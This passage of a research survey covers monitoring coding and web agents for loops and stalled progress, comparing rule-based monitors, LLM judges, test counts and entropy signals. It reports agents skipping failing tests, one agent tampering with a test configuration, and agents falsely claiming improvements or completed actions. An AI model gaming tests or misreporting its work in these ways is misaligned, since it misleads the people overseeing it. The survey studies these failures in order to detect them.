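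When the rule fires, the judge receives a digest with counts of edits, errors, test runs and repeated failures, and the agent's last 24 actions. The digest includes commands, the names of edited files and error signatures, but not the task or the contents of any file. Leaving these out reduces the number of tokens the judge has to process and makes it harder for the judge to start solving the task itself. The prompt instructs the judge to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress.

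The procedure then has several safeguards:

1. The guard consults the judge at most once every five turns. After each verdict that the agent is making progress, it waits five turns longer, up to a maximum of 20.
2. If the judge calls the agent stuck with a confidence of at least 0.7, the agent receives a message that describes the loop and suggests a different approach.
3. If the failures recur and the judge again calls the agent stuck, the guard ends the run.
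4. Without consulting the judge, the guard also ends a run that reaches 2.5 times its budget, but only if the agent has edited heavily, produced at least six errors and repeated a signature in at least 20% of its failing results.

In one run, the agent had edited a file 11 times by turn 18 without running a test, and the same failure had appeared three times. The judge classified it as stuck with a confidence of 0.72, just above the threshold. After the message, the agent looked at the existing tests, ran them and finished at turn 31. Without the guard, an agent took 42 turns to solve the same task. In another run, the guard forced the agent to stop at turn 25. An agent without the guard also failed that task, after 32 turns.

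Averages over 277 tasks, each run three times, were less striking:

| Model in Claude Code | Change in cost with the guard alone | Tasks solved without it | Tasks solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | −7.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | −5.4% | 74.0% | 72.6% |

The full system reduced costs by 18.4–30.9% across five combinations of agent and model, but most of the reduction came from leaving out unused tools and reminding agents of facts about each project. The guard's effect on success is unclear, since success rose with one model and fell by about the same amount with the other.

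Li and colleagues don't report how many of the judge's verdicts were correct. In the Sonnet runs, the guard called the judge about 11 times per project and sent about four redirecting messages. They acknowledge that the guard can mistake a difficult but productive task for a loop. Setting the turn budget also requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded. In the experiments, that information came from the benchmark's grader, and a harness in ordinary use would need another reliable source.

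### Rules and judges on the same tasks

Fixed rules have the advantage of always producing the same alarm for the same run, and a developer can trace each alarm to a particular pattern. LivePlan's checks take only milliseconds. LivePlan also argues that a model asked both to find problems and to give advice has an incentive to find a problem, even in a healthy run. But every rule depends on what its designer anticipated and on how the harness translates raw actions into the rule's terms.

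*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested LivePlan on other agents and compared it with a simplified version of Wink, in which a model gave guidance every five steps. All versions in the table used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the agent and GPT-5.2 for the monitor, on 300 repair tasks.

| Agent | No help | LivePlan | Judge every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 17.00% | 26.67% | 34.00% |
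| Moatless | 24.00% | 35.33% | 30.67% |

The order reverses between the two agents, probably because they express their actions differently. Moatless has 11 separate tools for purposes such as searching, editing and testing, so a rule can easily identify the phase of work. mini-swe-agent uses free-form shell commands for everything, and one command may search a file, change it and run a test. A rule may assign such a command to the wrong phase, but a judge can often work out its purpose. The judge was also called about ten times per task on mini-swe-agent, compared with two for LivePlan.

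In an earlier test by the same researchers, LivePlan never intervened in 35 of 152 failed runs. In those 35 runs, the agents repaired the wrong code, made a faulty change or fixed only part of the problem. The result shows LivePlan's limits as a general monitor for failure, but not that it missed 35 loops, because these errors can occur without repetition.

Models used as judges make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues also built Cadence, a monitor in which a model decides how strongly to intervene and checks more often after finding serious trouble. It solved 42.33% of tasks with mini-swe-agent and 39.67% with Moatless, more than the other monitors with either agent. But the researchers attributed 164 of the 284 failures they examined, or 57.7%, to the monitor. In 76 cases it misidentified the cause of the problem, in 65 it gave flawed or vague guidance, and in 23 the run ended before the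 first check.

Cadence's results also depend heavily on the model behind it. Replacing GPT-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro lowered the success rate on mini-swe-agent from 42.33% to 33.33%, with the agent and the scheduling settings unchanged. As with LivePlan, GPT-5.2's advantage could come from better detection, better advice or both. To separate them, researchers would need to apply both rules and judges to the same recorded runs and compare their alarms with labels from people who know how each run ended, which none of these studies did.

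### The four monitors on traces A and B

In trace A, the tests load an old copy of the code and the same failure remains, while in trace B the failures fall from five to zero. Suppose each agent had located `parse_date` before its first edit, so LivePlan had no missing phase to report.

| Monitor | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| LivePlan, if it compares full actions | No alarm | No alarm |
| LivePlan, if it ignores flags and the text of edits | Alarm for a cycle of editing and testing | The same alarm |
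| Wink, checking every five steps | Likely alarm, if the judge notices the unchanged failure | No alarm, if the judge notices the falling count |
| Gemini CLI | The run ends before the first check | The run ends before the first check |
| TokenEconomizer's rule | Possible alarm from round 2 | Depends on which failure the test report lists first |

LivePlan can't distinguish the traces at either level of detail, because its rules for cycles compare actions and thoughts but not test results. When an action repeats, it sends the agent a fixed message that the observation "has likely not changed", which would be true in trace A and false in trace B. The phase rule doesn't help either, because both agents switch between patching and validation at every step and so never stay in one phase for more than seven steps.

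TokenEconomizer's rule is better suited to trace A, because removing the numbers makes the four failure signatures identical. But in trace B, the test for stray spaces fails in each of the first three rounds. If the report lists that failure first, the signature is the same each time, and the rule may fire even though the number of failures is falling from five to one. The judge might then make the same mistake, because a digest made from signatures omits the number of failures. Removing file paths could also hide the cause of the failure in trace A, if the error line names the old copy that the tests load.

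Wink's judge has an advantage here because it receives the whole run, including the test reports. A capable model could detect that the same assertion fails after every edit and suggest checking which file the tests import. It could also miss the falling count in trace B and flag the repeated edits to one file, which are among its listed signs of a loop.

Gemini CLI's new prompt correctly distinguishes identical outcomes from debugging progress. However, on a longer version of trace A, its judge would not run until after 40 turns, or about 20 rounds of editing and testing. The history it receives then might be shortened and lack the test results.

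Small changes would help two of the monitors separate these traces. LivePlan could restart its search for cycles whenever the number of failing tests reached a new low, and TokenEconomizer could add the latest counts to its digest.

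## Software repair: tests, milestones and predictions of failure as progress signals

Counting failing tests separates traces A and B because a harness can run the code after each edit. Few other kinds of work allow this, so software repair is a good place to study how well progress can be measured during a run. Researchers also have information that a live monitor lacks. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from Python projects, includes a reference patch for each task (the change that fixed the real bug) and tests that the agent never sees.

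### Five milestones

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,500 runs, with five combinations of harness and model each attempting all 500 tasks. It recorded when each run first reached each of five milestones. In the table, a relevant file is one that the reference patch changes, and the ranges cover the five combinations.

| Milestone | Tasks on which the agent reached it | Does a monitor need the reference patch? |
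|---|---|---|
| M1: reads a relevant file | 97.8–99.8% | Yes |
| M2: edits a relevant file | 91.8–95.8% | Yes |
| M3: has edited every relevant file | 82.2–86.2% | Yes |
| M4: runs a validation command that passes | 1.4–4.4% | No, only the command and its result |
| M5: takes a "justified" action (reads or searches a relevant file, or runs a validation command) | 99.8–100% | Yes, except for validation commands |

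M1 and M5 carry almost no information, because nearly every run reaches them by its second step. M3 usually coincides with M2, since most of these tasks involve a single file. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 reached M3, editing every relevant file, on 82.2% of tasks but solved only 64.2%, so on at least 18% of tasks it changed the right files and still failed.

M4, a passing validation command, is the only milestone a live monitor could use as it stands, but it is the least reliable. The agents were recorded as reaching it in under 3% of runs, yet they solved about 73% of the tasks. Coding agents usually run tests, so the rule for recognising these commands probably misses most of them. For runs without a reference patch, the researchers suggest inferring the relevant files partly from edits that survive to the end, but a live monitor can't know which edits will survive either.

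Shu and colleagues also tested warning signs that need no reference patch. The most consistent was a "search loop", at least ten searches or file reads in a row with no edit or validation command, which resembles LivePlan's limit on steps in one phase. It occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. An alarm for it would have flagged about 1,130 runs, of which only 34% failed, compared with 27% of all runs. Part of this small difference may be due to task difficulty, since search loops occurred in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% on hard ones.

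### Failing tests as a measure of distance

The number of failing tests is closer to the goal than any list of files. To serve as a ranking function, it would have to fall at every step until the repair is complete. Three invented runs, each starting with four failing tests, show what can happen instead:

| Test run | Run 1: sound repair | Run 2: diagnosis, then repair | Run 3: weakened tests |
|---|---|---|---|
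| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In run 1, the agent corrects a shared function, which breaks seven more tests until the agent updates the code that calls the function. In run 2, it prints intermediate values to locate the fault and then fixes everything with one edit. In run 3, it marks the failing tests as "skip", one after another. Only run 3, which repairs nothing, satisfies the rule that the number of failing tests must always fall. The more lenient rule, which requires a new lowest count within every three test runs, allows run 1 to finish but stops run 2 just before the fix.

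The harness can prevent the trick in run 3 by counting failures on its own copy of the original tests. The count would then stay at four. The flat stretch in run 2 is harder, because an agent working through a long diagnosis looks the same as a stuck one until it succeeds.

Some flat stretches are clearly wasteful. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for agents rerunning the same tests without changing the code. They split each trace at its edits, grouped the test runs in each segment by the tests executed, and counted all but the last in each group as repeats. Such repeats occurred on 49.67–83.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. In one case, Claude Code ran the same Django test eight times without a new edit and hit the same module error each time, though it later solved the task. Trace A has no repeats by this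 measure, because the agent edits the code before every test run after the first.

A rise in the number of failing tests is also ambiguous. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests that build on the same code. Of the 12,401 tests that failed after some request, 27% passed again after a later one, typically one or two requests on, and about 75% were failing at the end of the chain. Failures that remained after a request was finished therefore usually lasted. But these figures come from the end of each request, so they don't show how often the number of failing tests rises and recovers within a single repair, as in run 1.

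A low count of failing tests doesn't mean that the work is nearly done, especially if the agent wrote the tests. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a compiler framework, 68.6% of Claude 4.7's failed attempts passed at least 90% of the tests that the agent had added. In 19 failed attempts, Codex 5.5 passed every new test but broke an existing one, so a monitor needs to run both new and existing tests.

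Many bug reports arrive without a test that reproduces the bug, so the count of failing tests may start at zero. *ExecCritic* (2026) has a separate agent write a regression test before the repair begins, and the harness accepts the test only if it fails on the untouched code. The agent gets up to five attempts. This procedure doesn't need the reference patch, so a harness could use it on real work. But a test that fails on the broken code might also fail on correct code, and then the count could stay above zero indefinitely even after a sound repair.

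### Finished without noticing

An agent whose results have stopped changing may be stuck, or it may have finished. Cim and colleagues could tell the two cases apart because they ran the hidden tests on every intermediate patch. They did so only after each run had ended, so the test results couldn't influence the agent.

Termination lag is the number of steps an agent takes after first producing a correct patch. In successful runs of Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, the median step was 30 for the first correct patch and 48 for stopping, and the median lag was 16 steps. For Laguna-XS.2, another open model, the median lag was 57 steps.

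Correct patches often appeared without visible progress beforehand. Among runs that produced a correct patch, the first edit to the source code was already correct in 38–82% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. For Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, the figure was 82%, and the median first edit came at step 30. So in a typical successful run of this agent, the number of failing tests would stay flat for about 30 steps and then drop straight to zero, as in run 2. A monitor that interrupted runs when the number didn't fall sooner would have stopped many of these.

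After the first correct patch, the agents spent 48–63% of their remaining steps on verification, such as running tests and writing further checks, and another 15–29% on exploring the code. This can look much like trace A to a detector that compares actions and results, because the agent runs similar commands and the results don't change. But here the unchanged result is a pass. If the agent in trace B ran its tests three more times after round 4, it would get "0 failed" each time, and the rule that requires a new lowest count would raise an alarm because the count can't fall below zero.

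A stuck agent may need new information or a different approach, while a finished agent should submit its work. Telling a finished agent to change its approach could make it damage a correct repair, which agents sometimes do unprompted. Kim and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 was repairing the plotting library Matplotlib and made an edit at turn 48 that exactly matched the first part of the reference patch. At turn 70 it added a similar edit with one reference too many, and the final patch failed the tests.

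A harness can't just stop the agent the first time the visible tests pass, because those tests may be incomplete. The termination lag is the number of steps a perfectly informed observer could save, and any real stopping rule would save fewer. Under a cautious rule, the harness would keep a copy of the code when all the visible tests pass. If the agent then worked for many steps without another edit, the harness would prompt it to name what remains to be checked.

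### Tasks that are blocked or already done

Sometimes the environment prevents an agent from making progress. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced twelve kinds of problem into 102 repair tasks, such as making the source files read-only. Six of the twelve require outside help. For each of these six, a fixed rule identifies the step at which the agent has seen enough to know that it needs help. If another user owns the source files, for example, the agent has seen enough once an edit has been refused and it has either seen who owns the files or failed to change their permissions.

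Across eight models, agents reached this point after an average of 7.5 steps and then made 38.9 more tool calls. In 34.0% of runs, they continued until the 80-step limit. The transcript contained evidence that they were stuck, but the agents didn't act on it.

One of the six problems cuts off the environment, so that every later call returns the same connection error. After enough evidence had appeared, Kimi K2.5 made a further 70.6 calls on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 74.0. But 79.3% of Kimi's calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 5.9% of Haiku's. An exact-match check on calls would therefore catch Kimi quickly but could miss Haiku for a long time, while a check that compared only the error messages would catch both.

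The researchers then added a tool that lets the agent hand the problem to a person. The share of runs that reached a limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the number of further calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5. But the tool also led the agent to give up early in some runs. In ten of 816 runs with a temporary fault that cleared after two failed calls, the agent handed over the task without a repair. As with polling, the agent can't tell from the first few error messages whether to wait or stop.

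For models that ignore the tool, Chen and colleagues built a monitor that collects related failures and shows them to the agent together. For example, it groups a refused edit with a refused permission change on the same path and the file's ownership. In a separate test with Qwen3-Coder-30B, this raised the share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%. Once the harness had removed the obstacle, the agent solved 21.8% of the tasks instead of 7.6%. The monitor looks for evidence that further progress is impossible and doesn't measure progress itself. It would find nothing in trace A, where every edit succeeds and the agent is never denied access.

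In another of the twelve conditions, the reported bug was already gone. The right response is to leave the code unchanged and report this, which agents did in only 10.7% of runs, or 11.5% with the handover tool. Lack of evidence explains little of this, since in 66–96% of runs, depending on the model, the agent had successfully run code related to the issue before making any edit. Four of the models reached a limit in 30–55% of these runs, while the other four almost never did. A regression test of the kind *ExecCritic* uses could help here, because if nobody can write one that fails on the original code, the bug may not exist.

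Blocked agents also occasionally tampered with the tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash, unable to edit the source of a Python library, put a substitute implementation in a test configuration file so that the tests would run it instead of the real code. The researchers detected such tampering in only five of 8,868 runs with a fault, some with the handover tool and some without. Even so, a harness that counts failures on its own copy of the tests must also restore the files that set them up.

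### Predicting failure from the early part of a run

A monitor could learn from past runs to predict which runs are likely to fail, without having to define progress. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of harness and model. They made predictions at seven transcript lengths between 5,000 and 60,000 tokens, and focused on 20,000. Nearly all runs were still going at that point, and in the largest dataset 87.5% of agents had already run a test and 32.8% had edited code.

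The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen successful run a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.50. The result depends heavily on which runs are compared. Suppose agents nearly always solve task X and nearly never solve task Y. A predictor that scores every run on X at 0.9 and every run on Y at 0.1 ranks almost all pairs correctly, but it can't identify which of two attempts at X is going wrong. They therefore also calculated a within-task AUC, which compares only attempts at the same task.

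At 20,000 tokens in the largest dataset, a predictor that used features of the bug report and counts of the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.61 across all tasks, compared with 0.57 for the bug report alone. Within tasks, it did no better than guessing. A small language model trained to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task also had a within-task AUC of 0.50. The signal appeared only later:

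| Tokens in the transcript | Within-task AUC, largest dataset | Runs still going |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | about 0.50 | nearly all |
| 30,000 | 0.52 | 93% |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 69% |
| 60,000 | 0.56 | 23% |

The usual measure, AUC across all tasks, can be very misleading. In an extreme case, the researchers gave a predictor only the success rate of other attempts at the same task. Its AUC was 0.97 across all tasks but 0.50 within tasks, which is no better than chance.

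They then used the recorded runs to simulate stopping unpromising attempts at 20,000 tokens and starting again, with a total budget of 75,000 tokens. For SWE-agent with Qwen3.5, restarting the lowest-scoring half of the runs solved 20.7% of tasks, and restarting the same number at random solved about 18.7%. Letting every run continue solved 28.7% and used slightly fewer tokens. Across 224 combinations of dataset, budget, threshold and restart method, continuing did better in 216 and tied in seven.

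Restarting does worse partly because the predictions are weak. A new attempt also has only 55,000 tokens left, so it can't complete a repair that needs 60,000, and it has to repeat the first attempt's exploration. The predictor's advantage over random restarts came almost entirely from stopping attempts at hard tasks, which were less likely to succeed anyway. A developer could identify many of those tasks before the run begins, without first using 20,000 tokens.

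These results don't rule out useful loop detection. The study predicted eventual failure from the early part of a run, but an agent can get stuck much later. It also tested restarts that discard everything. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier system that stopped failing runs but passed their edits to the next attempt, which raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the edits raised it to only 66.8%.

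### Measuring the chance of success directly

A more direct progress signal is the probability that the agent would succeed if it continued from its current state. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang et al., 2026) estimates this probability by restoring saved states of failed runs, letting the agent continue many times from each, and running the tests on the outcomes. This extends MaceMC's test for dead states, which checks only whether any continuation succeeds. If six of eight continuations from step 20 succeed but only one of eight from step 25 does, the agent probably made a serious mistake between those steps.

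In the main experiment, the agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 of them every time and never solved 28, which fits the finding that the task usually matters more than the attempt. For 47 failed runs on tasks of intermediate difficulty, the researchers calculated that restarting at a point chosen from the measured values would raise the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Finding that point took an average of 331 continuations per run, far too many for a live monitor.

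An LLM judge can't yet replace estimating the chance of success at each step. Four models read the same failed runs and tried to mark the agent's first mistake. In 26 of their 188 answers, they found no mistake. Of the other 162, only 7 marked the step with the largest drop in the estimated chance of success, while 67 marked an earlier step and 88 a later one. At 66% of the marked steps, the estimated chance didn't fall at all. Two of the models also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

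### Action entropy

The signals so far come from what the agent does. Another comes from the probabilities with which the model chooses its next action. Their spread is called action entropy and, for actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

If four actions are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, H is about 0.24 bits, and the model will nearly always choose that one action.

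Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, found that action entropy drifts away from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before an agent starts to loop. Their monitor uses the Mann–Whitney test to compare the entropies in a window of recent actions with a baseline from runs without loops. The test ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank lower.

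They tried two responses. Adaptive temperature makes the model's choices more random, and summarisation rewrites the history that the model reads.

| Model | Loop rate without help | With adaptive temperature | With summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Most of the looping remained, particularly in the smaller model. Changing the temperature reduced loops more, but summarisation better preserved the accuracy of strong models. This seems to conflict with the DeLoop experiments, in which summaries made Qwen3-8B loop about twice as often. The difference may arise because the DeLoop harness summarised to save space, while here summarisation was used to repair a history that was leading the agent into a loop.

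Other work also links loops to low entropy but gives reasons not to rely on entropy alone. *TIDE* found markedly lower entropy in steps that belong to loops and attributes this to overconfidence. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that a higher temperature reduces looping in reasoning models but doesn't correct the underlying errors, because the model still gives too little probability to the steps that would make progress. Normal entropy doesn't guarantee progress either. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues found that during training, models can produce reasoning that looks varied and has stable entropy but no longer depends on the input.

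Entropy can also be low whether or not the repetition is useful. An agent that fetches page after page of a list is highly predictable, and so is one that runs the tests after each edit, as in traces A and B. Entropy is better suited to triggering a closer check, such as comparing the latest test results, than to stopping a run.

The method also requires the probability of each token the model writes. A developer who runs an open model can record these probabilities, but a harness that calls a commercial model through an API gets them only if the provider returns them. Any harness can read the tests and edits in a transcript.

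## An autonomous web-service agent: when the evidence of progress lies outside the transcript

A harness can measure progress on a software repair by running the tests. It has no such test for an agent that tries to attract customers to a website, because success depends on what people do when they see the site. The transcript records what the agent changed and why it expected the change to work, but not whether anyone signed up.

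### Six weeks of accepted work

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent system that worked on a consumer web service for about six weeks. The system completed 61 cycles of planning and work. It evaluated 57 of them, judging its own results from the transcript, and accepted all 57. Meanwhile, visits, signups, payments and the site's presence in search engines stayed flat or at zero.

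The system accepted any cycle that produced a new way of analysing the situation. A repeated analysis would have failed this test, so a monitor that compared texts for repetition would have found nothing. In SPIN's terms, the designers had marked every new analysis as a progress state, so the run never completed a non-progress cycle.

The agent noticed that the figures weren't moving, but the loop continued because an analysis of the stagnation also counted as new. The operators then gave the decision to a separate process that read the service's records, and in the next cycles the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. Park and Choi don't report that signups rose afterwards. They treat this single case as motivation for an experiment, not as evidence of cause.

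### The controlled test

In the experiment, an agent edited a web app's landing page, signup steps and marketing text to increase signups. Each run had six cycles. In each cycle, the agent made a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the harness restored the last accepted version. The agent's model, tools and task stayed the same, and only the evaluator differed:

- **Self-assessment** accepted a change if the agent had edited files and explained why. The agent always did, so this evaluator accepted everything.
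- **A strong judge**, running on a more capable model than the agent's, read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can make a page heavier and reduce signups.
- **An external evaluator** accepted a change only if it raised the number of signups among simulated users.

A program simulates users with a formula based on four features of the web app: whether the landing page has a clear call to action (such as a "Sign up" button), how much data the page contains, how many steps the signup takes and how long the text is. The program combines these into a weighted score s, then uses the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to convert the score into a signup probability. It uses the same random numbers in every cycle of a run, so chance can't make a harmful change look like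 a gain.

The agent could have cheated if it had been able to reach the simulator. Park and Choi therefore ran the two in separate containers (isolated software environments), on networks with no route between them. The simulator could read the web app's files but not change them, and it kept its results in its own container. To test the barrier, they placed a secret string on the simulator's network. Before every run, a trusted program confirmed that it could fetch the string and that the agent could not, even with the exact address. Scans of the agent's output and files after each cycle never found the string. Even so, an agent that received the signup counts could work out the formula from them over a very long run.

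### What the agent and the judge got wrong

Park and Choi ran the test three times with each evaluator, which gave 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but in 56% of them signups fell or stayed the same. One run under self-assessment went like this:

| Cycle | Change | Effect on signups | Signups afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removes two signup steps | +14 | 47 |
| 2 | Rewrites the landing page with a clear call to action | +48 | 95 |
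| 3 | Removes a verification step | +9 | 104 |
| 4 | Adds text about the product's popularity | −6 | 98 |
| 5 | Puts an email field on the landing page | −1 | 97 |
| 6 | Adds a customer's testimonial | −6 | 91 |

The first three changes removed obvious obstacles. The next three followed common marketing advice, and each made the result slightly worse. All six changes were different, so a check for near-duplicates would probably have missed the decline.

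The results for all three evaluators are below. The counts were calculated from the published rates. The signup figures are averages over three runs, and the starting average was 33.3.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes without a gain | Accepted gains | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
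| External evaluator | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The judge accepted nine changes, of which four (44%) reduced signups. It rejected three of the eight real gains (38%). If we treat each rejection as an alarm, the judge's precision was 67% and its recall 60%, while rejecting every change would have given a precision of 56%. A judge that accepted nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least this well about 32% of the time, so the experiment doesn't establish that the judge could distinguish gains from losses.

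Its reasons were sensible. It accepted a restyled introduction with a list of benefits because it considered this a clean change that would make signing up easier, but the page became heavier and signups fell by 23. It rejected rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups because it suspected that they had broken some links.

The 44% depends on a change of definition. Park and Choi originally planned to count only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and there were none. They widened the definition to include accepted changes that caused losses, which are a worse error, and report both results.

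The external evaluator accepts only measured gains, so its perfect score is guaranteed by definition, and each of its runs ends at its highest point. It finished about 36 signups ahead of self-assessment. Half of that lead comes from keeping the best version, since self-assessment lost 18 signups after its peak. The other half comes from a higher peak, which could be chance because each method had only three runs.

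### A task the judge could check

Park and Choi also tested a task in which the files showed whether the agent had succeeded. The web app needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text. Every evaluator received this list. The judge now made no errors, accepting every change that met another requirement and rejecting all the others. Self-assessment still made errors, and half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing. Many of these came after the agent had met all five requirements and was still polishing the wording.

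In an earlier version of the experiment, the harness cut off part of the judge's input, and 17% of the changes the judge accepted on this task achieved nothing. These errors disappeared once the judge received the complete files, the exact edits and its earlier verdicts. A judge can therefore make mistakes because it wasn't given evidence that the files contain.

Another variant, again on the signup task, tested what the external evaluator's feedback contributed. The agent normally learned the current number of signups and the effect of its change, but here it learned only whether the evaluator had accepted the change. Final signups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 with full feedback, and the results of the two sets of runs overlapped, so the exact numbers seem to have added little. But because the evaluator based its verdict on a measurement, the agent could still learn from it whether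 the change had helped. The variant therefore doesn't separate the benefit of discarding bad changes from the benefit of learning about them.

### Access to outcomes or a better judge

Park and Choi conclude that what an evaluator can observe matters more than how capable it is. The contrast between the two tasks supports this, but the second task also required only a simple checklist instead of a difficult prediction. A stricter test would keep the signup task and vary both the judge's ability and its access to results. The pilot had only one judge, and the weaker evaluator it was compared with was a rule that accepts everything.

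The judge could already work out the page's size and the length of the text from the files, but it lacked the weights in the formula. With those, it could have predicted the direction of every change without contacting the simulator. Knowledge of how users respond can therefore replace a measurement in principle, and it helps make a judge good.

General-purpose models seem to have little of this knowledge. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked a model to predict from screenshots which of two versions of a web page had won a real test with users. The newer version had won 76% of the tests in the catalogue, so a model could score 76% by always choosing it. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Over 330 tests, the model's kappa was 0.14. On the tests with statistically significant results it was 0.11, which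 chance could explain. A more expensive model did no better, and 15 specialists who tried 50 of the tests were right 48.5% of the time.

Using several judges wouldn't solve the problem either. Two judges that differed in model or instructions agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, but they agreed with the real results at only about 0.2. Dooskin's company sells tools for this kind of prediction, which makes the mostly negative findings more credible.

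Models trained on past results do better. A system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) combines a fine-tuned model with a search of earlier papers. It correctly picked the better-performing of two ideas in language research 64.4% of the time, well ahead of human experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models fine-tuned on such comparisons could beat frontier models. Even so, a judge that is wrong more than a third of the time is better suited to choosing what to test first than to deciding whether a change worked.

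Judges can also fail to use evidence they have. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 1,730 failed customer-service runs, in 616 of which the agent claimed to have completed an action that it hadn't. None of the five judge models tested could distinguish these runs from real successes with an AUC above 0.65 (guessing gives 0.50), even with the full task specification. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on labelled runs reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. The judges had treated confident closing messages as evidence of completion.

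These results support a narrower conclusion than Park and Choi's. An evaluator needs either current measurements of real outcomes or training on past ones, and a more capable general model is a poor substitute for either. The evaluator's quality still matters, because it has to use the evidence correctly.

### Whether the measure is right

The external evaluator also has a weakness, because it accepts any change that raises its measure. When the agent removed the email verification step, simulated signups rose. The judge rejected such a change on the grounds that it would only add unverified accounts. Park and Choi count the rejection as an error but acknowledge that the reason for it was sound, and on a real service the rejection might have been correct.

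The error rates also depend on the weights Park and Choi chose. If testimonials had a positive weight, the agent would have made fewer harmful changes and the judge fewer mistakes. Park and Choi defend their choice with published experiments in which around two-thirds of the ideas experts found plausible failed to improve the measured result. They claim only that the gap between the evaluators exists, not that it would be the same size elsewhere.

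Simulated users based on language models would look more realistic but raise a similar problem. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) compared a model's responses to different headlines with data from real readers. The uncorrected responses recovered only 39% of the real effect. Calibrating them against human data closed the gap, but confirming that the calibration holds for a new kind of change requires testing that change on people.

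### Late and noisy outcomes

The simulator responds at once and without noise, while real signups vary from day to day. Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors a day, 5% of them sign up, and a change raises the rate to 5.5%. Expected daily signups rise from 50 to 55, but the difference between two days typically varies by about ten through chance alone. If an evaluator compares one day before the change with one day after and accepts any increase, it will reject this real improvement about a third of the time. It will also accept a change with no effect about 48% of the time.

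A reliable comparison takes far longer. An 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level requires about 31,000 visitors per version, or two months of traffic in total. The agent in the field case completed about ten cycles a week, so it would finish about 90 cycles before the first one's result was known.

The evaluator therefore needs a third verdict, "not yet known", and the harness has to decide what the agent may do in the meantime. It could test several changes together, which gives up the ability to tell which of them helped. It could also use a quicker measure in place of the final one. Persson and colleagues adapt two conditions for this from the theory of surrogate outcomes:

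- Among similar users with the same value of the quick measure, the change makes no further difference to the final outcome.
- The relation between the quick measure and the final outcome is the same now as when someone last measured it.

If the final outcome is paying customers and the quick measure is signups, removing email verification breaks the first condition. It adds signups by people who will never pay, so the same number of signups now yields fewer paying customers.

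The evaluator in the field case had a different fallback. When the service's figures were at zero, it could still accept a cycle that presented evidence such as a saved code change or a live web address. This rule stops an agent from writing analyses forever, but the agent could satisfy it by releasing one useless change after another, because such evidence confirms activity but not progress.

Few designers seem to rely on delayed results. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) classified 50 published agent loops by how they check their work. Thirty-five relied mainly on fixed checks or rules that run immediately, 11 on a model's judgment and one on a person. Only three relied mainly on what Macedo calls "field truth", such as a customer's response, which is real but slow to arrive.

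### A research task without gains for weeks

In research, even a prompt and accurate measure can stay flat while the work is going well. Suppose that two agents each try to improve a program that forecasts electricity demand with an average error of 8%. After four weeks, neither has reduced it:

| Week | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrains the same model five times and finds that the error varies by 0.2 points by chance | Adjusts the learning rate |
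| 2 | Doubles the training data, with no effect | Adjusts the learning rate again and reports an error of 7.9% |
| 3 | Uses the actual weather instead of the forecast, with no effect | Adds a layer to the network |
| 4 | Splits the error by date and finds most of it on public holidays | Adds another layer |

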